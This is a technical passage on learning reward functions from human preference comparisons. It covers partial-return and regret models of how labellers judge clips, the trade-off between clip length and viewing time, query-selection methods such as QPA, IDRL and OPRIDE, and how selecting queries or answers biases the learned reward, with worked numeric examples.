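The times and error rates are invented, but they show why a medium length can be best. The first few minutes of context prevent many mistakes, and later minutes prevent fewer. If the surroundings reduced the error rate only to 20 per cent, reading the step alone would be more efficient. Forks reduce the time spent reading context, because the labeller reads the shared history once for both continuations.

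The answer to a question can depend on whether the labeller judges only what happens in the clip or also what it leads to. The table does not account for this, because it is based on the assumption that each question has one right answer.

### Partial return and regret

The Bradley–Terry formula used in most of this work compares the sums of reward within the two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the **partial return** and doubt that people judge by it. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash. The other shows the car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, yet most people would probably prefer the second.

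Their alternative is **regret**, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an ideal policy would go on to collect from state $s$. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $R$ is the partial return. Regret is what the agent could have earned from the start of the clip, minus what it earned during the clip and could still earn afterwards. Flawless behaviour has a regret of zero, and any mistake makes it positive. The probability that a labeller prefers the first clip is then

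$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

If chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues add up $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ over the steps, where $Q^*$ is the action value under the ideal policy. The sum therefore depends on the expected results of decisions. Buying a lottery ticket that wins gives a high partial return, but it still has positive regret because it was a bad bet.

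### A clip that ends one step too early

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching a door. From four steps away, the most it can earn is 6 points. Two three-step clips start there. In clip A, the robot walks straight towards the door, and the clip ends one step short of it. In clip B, it walks the other way and picks up a coin worth 1 point at every step.

| | Clip A, towards the door | Clip B, after the coins |
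|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | 0 |
| Best possible total after the clip | 9 | 3 |
| Regret | 6 − (−3 + 9) = 0 | 6 − (0 + 3) = 3 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 95% | 5% |

The two accounts predict opposite labels. If both clips ran one step longer and the robot in B picked up another coin, A would include the delivery and have a partial return of 6, compared with 0 for B. Both accounts would then predict that people choose A at least 98 per cent of the time.

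Knox and colleagues point out that the accounts always agree when two clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided chance plays no part. A project can therefore avoid the problem by showing both branches of a fork to the end, but this means a lot of reading when runs are long.

A mismatch between how people judge and how engineers assume they judge also changes what the reward model learns. If labellers judge by regret but the engineers fit a model that assumes they judge by partial return, then, as the title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests, the model learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the example, the model would give 0 to a step towards the door and −1 to a step after a coin, while the true rewards are −1 and 0.

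An agent trained on those numbers would still walk to the door, because any other route loses points. But comparisons of equally long clips can't determine the zero point. If the reward model added 1 to every step, a step towards the door would earn 1 and a step away nothing. The agent could then pace back and forth, earning a point every second step, and never make the delivery.

### How people judged three-step clips

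Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by asking Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Each step cost money for fuel, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Participants learned these amounts and practised driving, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The team excluded 58 of the 143 participants for failing a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers.

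Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. In terms of probability, regret typically gave a person's actual answer about 56 per cent and partial return about 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neither account predicted individual answers well, partly because the team deliberately included many pairs on which the two disagreed.

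A more flexible formula, with a separate weight for each part of regret, shows more clearly what people considered. With the weight on the reward within the clip scaled to 1, the weight on the final state's value was 0.94 and the weight on the starting state's value was −0.53. Under regret, these two weights would be 1 and −1, and under partial return, both would be 0. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it collected on the way, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was.

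The team also trained reward models on random subsets of the answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, assuming regret led to a near-optimal policy more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to one. Partial return reached that level only with the help of a second batch of pairs designed to improve its results. The team collected that batch because, with only the first batch of answers, assuming partial return produced policies worse than moving at random.

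These participants knew the rules and could see the whole map, so they could easily judge where a clip was heading. Labellers who see three steps of a coding run may not be able to tell. The instructions probably matter too. Knox and colleagues are confident that training and the labelling interface can influence how people judge. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw, which may have pushed them towards judging by partial return.

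### What unlimited answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what a reward model could learn from unlimited answers to every possible pair of clips. They call an account of preferences identifiable if those answers are always enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

Regret is identifiable. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal clips always rank highest. They contain exactly the actions that an optimal policy can take, so the ranking determines the optimal policies.

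If labellers compare clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip, their answers can't always identify the best policy, and one reason is clip length. Suppose an agent can give up at once and lose 10 points, or follow a two-step path to the exit. The path is better if each step loses 4 points, for a total of 8, but worse if each step loses 6, for a total of 12. With one-step clips, a labeller who never makes mistakes prefers a step on the path to giving up in both cases, so we can't tell from the answers which policy is right. Two-step clips would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed clip length by making the path one step longer than the clip.

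Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a gamble is equally likely to win some prize or lose 10 points. An error-free labeller judging by partial return always ranks the winning clip first, the safe one second and the losing one last, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Both problems apply strictly only to labellers who never err, because how often real labellers make mistakes gives some information about the size of the rewards.

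If runs can end at different times, the undetermined zero point is a problem even when labellers do make mistakes. It could keep the delivery robot pacing back and forth.

These results favour regret in theory, but it is hard to use because it requires the values of an ideal policy, which change whenever the reward model does. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using policies they had computed in advance for 70 other reward functions. Their reward was a weighted sum of six features, and they left applying regret to deep networks for later work. Regret also depends on labellers recognising optimal behaviour, which is least likely in the expert tasks where their time is most expensive.

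### Judging what the current policy will do next

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes people as adding the reward in the clip to the reward they expect the policy they are watching to earn afterwards. Labellers then only have to guess how the agent will carry on, which is less demanding than knowing the ideal policy.

What the labeller expects to happen after the clip can change the label. If the labeller expects the delivery robot to behave perfectly from then on, clip A is worth −3 + 9 = 6 and clip B is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so A should win 95 per cent of the time, as under regret. If the labeller has instead noticed that this robot can't open doors, and expects it to lose another 10 points after either clip, A is worth −13 and B −10, and the prediction reverses. A labeller who reasons this way is partly judging the robot's policy at the time.

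SP3O trains the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model, and its clips can start from different states. It estimates the size of the difference between two clips by asking for several judgements of the same pair, and each extra judgement adds viewing time. If three out of four judgements favour the first clip, the estimated difference is $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$.

Assmus and colleagues conclude, from both an analysis of the algorithm's error and a small experiment, that clips should be neither too short nor too long. The formulas suggest that short clips are a problem because the label depends more on the labeller's guess about what comes next. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an error in that guess keeps 91 per cent of its weight after a 10-step clip but only 37 per cent after a 100-step clip.

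A different problem with long clips is that a few of them can dominate the training. To reuse answers as the policy changes, the algorithm weights each clip by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it, multiplying the ratios for all the steps. If each action has become 1.1 times as likely, the weight is 2.6 for a 10-step clip and 117 for a 50-step one. A conventional reward model doesn't use these weights, so its best clip length may be different.

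### Simulated labellers and viewing time

For *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulation to land a spacecraft, move the Hopper, move a cheetah-like robot and close a drawer with a robot arm. Several teachers with conflicting priorities compared pairs of segments. These teachers were all programs that computed their preferences from hidden rewards.

As in *PEBBLE*, the agent first explored without a reward. The system then picked pairs from that behaviour at random. Adikari and colleagues report that choosing pairs by entropy helped only modestly. Random choice already covered a wide range of behaviour and needed no extra machinery.

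The system also asked each teacher to judge under slightly different priorities from one query to the next, because one answer shows only how a teacher ranks two segments under one set of priorities. A program can do this perfectly, but a person may find it hard to care a little more about energy use in one question and a little less in the next.

If careful selection adds so little, a project may gain more by changing how much of each run people see. Experiments with simulated labellers can't show how much is too much, because a program can process a 500-step segment without using any human attention or missing anything.

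### Pointing out details in a long clip

A project can show full videos instead of clips and help people find the important parts. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, started by watching 12 people, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, compare full videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. Each person judged 36 pairs in an average of 15.4 minutes, or about 26 seconds per pair, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for the 2017 clips.

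Afterwards, participants watched recordings of their screens and explained how they had decided. They had overlooked less obvious features of the robot's behaviour, found it hard to stay focused and had trouble settling on criteria. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, but gave collisions a different priority after seeing it push one down and still pick it up. Participants also said they would consider contact force and power use, which a video doesn't show, if they had the information.

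Lyu and colleagues then built an interface that marks key frames in the videos and highlights each run's unusual features. It shows varied pairs first to help people form criteria, adjusts the order of pairs to suit their difficulty, and monitors whether answers are consistent. They tested it with 42 people, who each judged 105 pairs with either the new interface or a conventional one. Labels from the new interface were significantly more consistent, and its users noticed more details, found it easier to form criteria and were less bored. They didn't report a significantly higher mental load, but they took significantly longer.

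The extra time could still be worthwhile. If the error rate fell from 25 to 15 per cent, the maximum information per answer would double, from 0.19 to 0.39 bits, so labellers could take twice as long without a loss. But consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. An interface that highlights speed on every pair may lead everyone to judge by speed, even people who would otherwise have cared more about something else.

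The participants' reports of tiredness somewhat support the idea that labellers become less careful over a session. But these reports come from 12 people after about 15 minutes of work, and they don't measure how errors grow.

### Labelling groups of states together

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, removed clips altogether and asked people to judge many single states at once:

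1. The current policy acts, and a program draws the resulting states as points on a map. States that look alike or have similar predicted rewards appear close together.
2. The labeller moves the mouse over the points to see an image of each state, draws loops around groups of similar states and ranks the groups.
3. The program turns the ranking into comparisons between every state in a higher group and every state in a lower one.
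4. The reward model trains on those comparisons, the policy trains on the updated reward, and the process repeats.

Ranking five groups of 20 states gives 4,000 comparisons, although many of them are nearly the same. On Reacher, a simulated arm, comparing pairs of single states took 3,345 seconds of labelling to reach its best result, and ranking groups matched that result in 1,330 seconds. On the cheetah-like robot, the pairs took 12,489 seconds and the groups took 1,800. On a third task, Swimmer, the two methods did about equally well.

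Each ranking takes longer than an ordinary query, but total labelling time was 2.5 to 7 times shorter. Most of the labellers were simulated, and their labelling times were based on short trials with real people. A real person taught the agent on Reacher and Swimmer and did about as well as the simulated labeller or better. The sevenfold saving, on the cheetah task, was measured only with simulated labellers.

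The comparison also favours the new method because its rival used comparisons of single frames, which the 2017 study had found less efficient than clips. The goals were unusually easy to see in a still image: an arm reaching a dot, a robot standing on its head, and a swimmer curled into a horseshoe. A still image wouldn't show whether an airline's agent had asked for consent before changing a booking.

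### Working out which states mattered afterwards

Long clips make it unclear which states led to the labeller's answer, but a program can estimate this without more work from the labeller. Hindsight PRIOR, the method in Verma and Metcalf's *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), trains a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in the environment, and measures how much attention it gives each earlier state and action when predicting. Verma and Metcalf assume that the states most useful for predicting the future are also the ones a person would notice.

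The program then spreads the clip's predicted total reward over its steps in proportion to that attention. If the predicted total is 10 and the attention on four steps is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the target rewards are 1, 2, 6 and 1. As the reward model learns to predict the labels, an extra term in the loss penalises it for differing from these targets.

The method adds no viewing time. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, it reached a success rate of at least 80 per cent with as little as half the feedback earlier methods needed. It also recovered 20 per cent more reward there on average, and 15 per cent more on a set of simulated control tasks.

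These are good results for such a small change, but the assumption behind them won't hold everywhere. An email to the wrong client may be the worst step in a run and still be useless for predicting the agent's next action. The targets in a clip also all have the same sign, so if a clip has a positive total but contains one conspicuous mistake, the extra term pulls the mistake's reward upwards and the labels have to offset this.

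### Asking for reasons

Labellers can also give reasons for their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road robot. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. The labeller picked the better clip and marked one or more reasons, such as safer clearance, a shorter path or smoother movement. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons.

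People can give reasons for their choice without watching any more footage, though they need a little more time to decide and click. Three tick boxes can add up to three bits of information to the one bit in the choice. However, the reasons apply to the whole clip, so "safer clearance" doesn't show when the robot kept its distance.

With the learned human reward added to the ordinary task reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 67.5 per cent for the task reward alone. That comparison measures the benefit of the human feedback as a whole, not of the reasons alone. To measure what the reasons add, a project has to compare reward models trained on the same choices with and without the reasons. It would also have to account for the time spent on the boxes, which the labeller could have used to answer more questions.

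## Whether the question matters to the current policy

A labeller's answer can improve the reward model without changing the agent's behaviour. A query is **relevant to the policy** if at least one possible answer would change what the agent learns to do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four moves to fetch food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only needs ratings of the apple and the corn. If it were trying to learn the whole reward function, it would ask about all four.

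Suppose the person has already rated the apple at 6 points. The cherry and the pear are each equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and the corn is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. The pear is out of reach, and the robot has to choose between the apple and the corn. The corn is worth 5 points on average, so for now the robot takes the apple.

| Foods the person rates next | Average error of the four estimates | Average gain in points collected |
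|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 0 |
| Cherry and pear | 0.75 | 0 |
| Corn | 2.5 | 1 |

Rating the cherry and the pear removes most of the error, but the robot takes the same route whatever the answers are. Rating the corn removes much less error, but half the time it leads the robot to switch to the corn and gain 2 points. Each rating provides one bit of information, so information gain can't be used here to tell a useful question from a useless one.

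The last column shows the expected value of information, the ideal criterion that is usually too costly to compute. Its general formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_\pi \bar G(\pi \mid y)\Big] - \max_\pi \bar G(\pi)$$

where $\bar G(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from policy $\pi$ given the labels so far, and $\bar G(\pi \mid y)$ is the same after the answer $y$. If one policy is best after every possible answer, the gain is zero. As cheaper substitutes, researchers have asked only about what the agent does now, or only about what separates the policies that might be best.

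### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Many learning algorithms for robots store past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it after the policy has changed. PEBBLE does this and also draws its queries from stored runs. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that drawing queries this way wastes labels, because labellers often judge behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce.

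The first test used a point that has to cross a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as quickly as possible. The point can move up to 1 unit along each axis per step, and its hidden reward is minus its distance from the goal. PEBBLE trained the agent on eight labels, each comparing two five-step segments. After a random first pair, one version kept choosing pairs at random from the stored runs, another chose them by disagreement, and a third chose them from the most recent runs.

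Selecting segments at random or by disagreement tended to pick ones far from where the current policy went. The version that used recent runs learned significantly better. Its learned reward differed from the true reward but discouraged detours more strictly.

Eight labels on such a simple task are weak evidence, so the team also checked three simulated walking and running tasks. They calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the selected clips. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's clips. When the team changed only the selection rule, to pick clips from recent runs, the likelihood rose substantially and the agents learned considerably better.

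Hu and colleagues think this misalignment explains why choosing by disagreement often does little better than random choice, but it can't be the whole explanation. They note that algorithms which learn only from fresh experience don't have the problem. The 2017 study used such algorithms, and random pairs still beat disagreement on some of its tasks.

### Drawing queries from recent runs

Their remedy, QPA, repeats these steps:

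1. The agent acts, and the program stores each run both in the full history and in a small buffer that keeps only the latest runs, usually ten.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws random pairs of segments from the small buffer and sends them to the labeller.
3. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets with the same label, and trains the reward model on them.
4. It recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.
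5. It updates the agent's action values and policy, taking half of the experience from the small buffer and half from the full history.

The last step keeps the action values accurate in the same places as the reward model. If the average reward error on the current policy's behaviour is at most $\epsilon$, and the average error in estimating action values from the learned reward is at most $\alpha$, the total error in the action values is at most

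$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. At a discount of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can add up to 1 to the error in the values. The bound covers only what the current policy does, so it gives no assurance about actions the policy never takes.

The team compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that also trains on the reward model's own confident predictions. Both baselines chose queries by disagreement. A program supplied the labels, and each average is over five training runs.

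| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-like robot, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
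| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

On the walking task, QPA scored 672 with 60 labels, more than PEBBLE's 571 with 150. QPA had the highest average of the three methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget, but some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the drawer task, the standard deviations were over 40 percentage points, so a lead of 7 points is weak evidence that it performs better.

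These scores combine the effects of the selection rule, the mixed replay and the snippets. When the team added the parts to PEBBLE one at a time, the selection rule helped. They concluded that QPA needed both the rule and the mixed replay to succeed. The snippets helped on most tasks but not all.

The most direct test of recency kept the rest of QPA the same and drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the full history. Performance fell on the locomotion tasks, but Hu and colleagues published learning curves without stating the size of the fall. QPA also lost its advantage on a task in which a four-legged robot had to run when the buffer held 50 runs. The buffer can also be too small. Two segments drawn from only five runs are more likely to look alike, which may be why five runs did not always work better than ten.

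Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs for the cheetah-like robot by hand, skipping those they found hard to judge. QPA again learned more from the labels than PEBBLE did. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and the labellers knew the method.

### Questions that separate the best candidates

Recent behaviour can still produce irrelevant questions, such as one about a cherry that the robot collects on every route. Lindner and colleagues look for questions that could change which policy is best. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), works like this:

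1. Draw several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and train a candidate policy for each.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. From the available queries, choose the one whose answer is expected to provide the most information about that difference.
4. Ask it, update the probabilities of the reward functions and return to step 1.
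5. When the budget runs out, train the final policy on the average reward function.

If $f_\pi(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ is expected to visit state $s$, the difference in step 2 is

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \sum_s \big[f_{\pi_1}(s) - f_{\pi_2}(s)\big]\, r(s)$$

A state that both candidates visit equally often has a weight of zero, so the method ignores the cherry, however uncertain its value is. The method also puts little effort into separating two policies that earn almost the same reward, since choosing the worse one would reduce the reward only slightly.

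In the clearest test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of its behaviour, and each method was limited to 20 questions. The table shows how much less true reward each method's agent earned than an agent trained on the true reward function.

| How the method chose queries | Shortfall, swimming robot | Shortfall, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
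| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| By information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, updating the candidates after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, training the candidates only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random. IDRL produced much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. It first chose questions about clips near the starting point, then about clips farther along the corridor as the policy improved, while the other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor.

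The advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving task, IDRL was only slightly ahead of ordinary information gain. The team then tested a version with a deep reward model on eight standard robot tasks, using 1,400 comparisons labelled by a program. This version learned faster on average and was clearly better on the Hopper, but worse than random choice on the Half-Cheetah.

Training the extra candidates also takes time. The deep version needed about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler methods. At the 2017 rental price of about $25 a day, the extra 60 hours would cost about $63, less than a single expert judgement at $73. The same fourfold increase could be prohibitive for a large language model.

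### Choosing from a fixed dataset

Some projects have a collection of recorded runs and can't let the agent produce more. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose queries from such a collection by comparing values instead of rewards:

1. Train two or more reward models on the answers so far.
2. Use each reward model to train a value function on the recorded runs.
3. Choose the pair of trajectories for which the value functions disagree most about the difference in value.
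4. Ask the labeller, add the answer and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Give every recorded step the average learned reward, and train the policy on the result.

For two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and two value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$, the score in step 3 is

$$\big|\,[V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)] - [V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)]\,\big|$$

If $V_1$ gives the trajectories 10 and 4 and $V_2$ gives them 4 and 9, the score is 11, because each function rates a different trajectory higher. If $V_2$ gives them 7 and 1, the score is zero. The functions still give each trajectory a different value, but both rate the first 6 higher than the second, so a comparison would not help.

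Yang and colleagues use an example with four actions to explain why values work better than rewards for choosing what people compare. Two of the actions lead to a dead end and have uncertain immediate rewards between −1 and 1. The other two earn no immediate reward but lead to states with high returns. Under a rule based on reward disagreement, people would compare the first two actions, although a good policy would take neither.

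Tests of the method on robot-arm tasks used ten labels per task, again generated by a program. A comparison on seven of these tasks changed only the selection rule. The average score was 58 when pairs were chosen at random, 57 when they were chosen by disagreement about rewards, and 83 when they were chosen by disagreement about values. About two thirds of the gain over random pairs came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, but the value-based rule had the highest score on all seven.

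In a wider comparison on ten tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65 and IDRL 57. Part of that lead may come from how OPRIDE trains the final policy. Where the value estimates vary most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7, so uncertain long-term rewards count for less. OPRIDE scored lower than IDRL on some tasks outside these ten, such as basketball (61 to 83).

Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons of clips per game, across five Atari games. OPRIDE scored higher than the rival methods on every game, with 257 in Breakout, for example, against 154 for IDRL. The description mentions only questions that OPRIDE chose, so it is unclear which labels the rival methods received and how much of OPRIDE's gain came from its choice of questions.

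These results complicate a conclusion from *LEMUR*. Partly because choosing segments by entropy had helped so little, Adikari and colleagues inferred that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which segments people compare. But a rule that considers which policy would be best might help more.

### Places the policy has not reached yet

The main objection to asking only about recent behaviour is that the reward model learns nothing about other behaviour. *PB$^2$* (2025) raises this objection to QPA, arguing that the method creates blind spots in the preference model and can trap an agent in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

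When labels don't cover a behaviour, the reward model may score it too high or too low, and the second error is harder to detect. Suppose a coding agent always repairs a faulty function instead of replacing it with a standard library. Its recent runs contain no replacements, so no labels cover them. If the reward model scores replacements too high, the policy will start making them and labellers will soon see the results. But if it scores them too low, the agent may never try one, and no later query will reveal the mistake.

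Continued labelling deals fairly well with the first problem, and the 2017 Pong agent is an example of what can go wrong without it. But it helps only until the labelling budget runs out. In some of Hu and colleagues' tasks, QPA learned quickly at first, then stopped improving once there were no more labels. When they spread a larger budget over all of training, the four-legged robot learned to run better than one trained on the true reward.

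The second problem is harder. Hu and colleagues reply that the agent can explore even if the queries aren't chosen to encourage exploration. Their learning algorithm rewards the policy for varying its actions, and any new behaviour enters the buffer of recent runs. Performance fell when they removed this reward, which shows that exploration is important. But random variation around the current policy may never lead to a very different one.

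The test with 20 and 50 per cent of queries drawn from the full history suggests that adding older behaviour is a poor solution. The states the agent visited in old runs may have little to do with those it will visit later. The test doesn't rule out that a smaller share would help, and it doesn't measure the effect of queries on behaviour that is new to the agent.

Other methods try to produce such behaviour. *SENIOR* uses an exploration bonus that grows with the ratio of a state's density in the labelled clips to its density in the agent's experience. Densities of 0.06 and 0.01 give a ratio of 6 and a large bonus, while densities of 0.06 and 0.12 give a ratio of only 0.5. Ni and colleagues reduce the bonus as training goes on. Their agents did better with the bonus, but it doesn't lead them to states that no labeller has seen, because a state unlike anything in the labelled clips has a ratio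 near zero.

*PB²* proposes training a population of agents that behave differently and drawing queries from all of them. IDRL similarly uses candidate policies, which show where the agent might go if the reward turned out to be different. In the deep version of IDRL, using clips from the candidates mostly improved the results, although the swimming robot did better without them. But every candidate follows from a reward function that is plausible under the model, so if all those functions undervalue library replacements, no candidate will make one.

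With a fixed dataset, the agent can't explore at all. Yang and colleagues' error bound for this case contains a term that grows with the square root of

$$C = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where $d^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the share of time the best policy spends in state $s$ and $\mu(s)$ is that state's share of the data. If the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time in a state that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, $C$ is at least 200, and the term is at least 14 times as large as with perfect coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses a related measure, the coverage of one policy by another, to analyse how language models learn from preferences.

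Developers who want to reuse a reward model have another reason to ask about a wider range of behaviour. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that works in other environments, because it skips any question that doesn't help in the current one. For example, a robot that never asked about a pear because it was out of reach would have to ask about it in a kitchen where the pear is within reach.

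## How selection distorts the learned reward

**Selection bias** is a systematic error in the learned reward caused by which queries a project asked or which answers it kept. It can distort what a reward model learns from the questions people did answer, so it can do more damage than leaving a question out. A robot that never asked about the pear has learned nothing about pears, but what it learned about the corn is still right. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't reduce selection bias, and it makes the reward model more confident in the error.

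Selection can bias the learned reward, depending on whether the reward model is flexible enough to represent what people want and whether the project picked its pairs before or after seeing the answers.

### When selection does no harm

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrote the usual cross-entropy loss in a form that makes the effect of selection easy to see. With unlimited answers, the loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

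$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} f \; D\big(p \,\|\, \hat p\big)$$

where $f$ is how often a pair appears in the data, $p$ is how often the first segment wins when it does, and $\hat p$ is the reward model's prediction. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ and $\hat p$ are equal and positive otherwise.

A selection rule that depends only on the segments changes $f$ but not $p$. If the reward model can match $p$ on every pair, every term becomes zero whatever $f$ is. A project can then show near misses a hundred times as often as they occur and still learn the right reward.

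Rules such as disagreement use earlier answers to choose each question, but they choose it before anyone answers it. David MacKay argued in 1992 that a Bayesian learner can ignore this kind of selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) reply in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that his argument assumes the model is correct.

Even a correct model learns nothing about pairs that are never compared, and the compared pairs must also link the clips to one another. Suppose labellers compare motorway clips only with each other, and city clips only with each other. Adding 10 to the score of every motorway clip changes none of the predictions, so the answers can't show whether a motorway route is better than a city route. Pukdee and colleagues found that the number of labels a project needs depends on two things: these links, which they call connectivity, and the size of the gaps in reward.

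### A reward model with one weight for speed

Suppose a delivery robot works in a large building, and labellers want it to drive fast in open space and slowly near people. The two clips in each pair differ only by one unit of speed. The extra unit is worth +1 in open space and −1 near people, so by the Bradley–Terry formula, labellers pick the faster clip 73 per cent of the time in open space and 27 per cent of the time near people. The reward model has a single weight for speed.

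If 10 per cent of the queries show the robot near people, the faster clip wins $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.269 = 0.685$ of the comparisons. The weight that fits best is the logarithm of the odds:

$$w = \log\frac{0.685}{0.315} \approx +0.78$$

A rule that selects dramatic moments will pick many close encounters with people. If these make up 60 per cent of the queries, the faster clip wins only 45 per cent of the comparisons, and the weight on speed falls to −0.19. The robot then learns to move slowly everywhere, although the labellers' preferences have not changed and they answered every question honestly.

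**Importance weighting** can undo the change. Each answer gets a weight equal to its situation's share of ordinary behaviour, divided by its share of the queries. That is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 in open space and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 near people, and it brings the speed weight back to +0.78. But a few heavily weighted answers now dominate the estimate. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

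$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it comes to 49 per cent of the number of answers, so 1,000 answers are worth about 490 unweighted ones.

The restored speed weight of +0.78 is also dangerous, because it rewards the robot for hurrying past people. Importance weighting recovers the compromise that random queries would have produced, and that compromise may not be good.

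A separate weight for speed near people would improve the reward model. The model would then learn the correct weights of +1 and −1 from either mix of queries, and choosing more close encounters would become an advantage. With 1,000 answers, raising the share of close encounters from 10 to 60 per cent cuts the standard error of the weight near people from 0.23 to 0.09, while the standard error of the other weight rises only from 0.08 to 0.11.

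The problem can also affect deep networks, which can represent far more than one weight, because no network can distinguish two situations that give it the same inputs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. When the reward model's inputs included everything that affected the labels, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. When the inputs left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded in only 4 per cent. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent, even though the robot didn't observe the food.

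The same problem can arise when a filter uses information that the reward model lacks. Suppose an agent often writes "your refund is on its way", which is nearly always true. A filter selects runs where the refund failed, and labellers mark the sentence down. If the reward model reads only the conversation, it learns to score the sentence low.

### Keeping only some of the answers

Selecting comparisons by their answers biases the learned reward even if the reward model is correct, because it changes $p$. Suppose people prefer segment A to segment B 70 per cent of the time, and three labellers judge the pair independently. To get clean data, the project keeps only unanimous pairs. All three choose A with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and B with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$, so the project keeps 37 per cent of such pairs, and A wins 93 per cent of those. The estimated gap in reward rises from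 0.85 to 2.54, exactly three times the true gap.

Tripling every gap in reward doesn't change which behaviour ranks higher, but it can still affect training. Developers of language models commonly subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point, and if the rewards are three times as large, that penalty has only a third of its intended effect. If some topics have three labellers and others one, the model also learns that differences within the first group of topics matter three times as much. Close calls also become rarer, because the project keeps 86 per cent of pairs on which people agree 95 per cent of the time but only 25 per cent of those on which they are evenly split.

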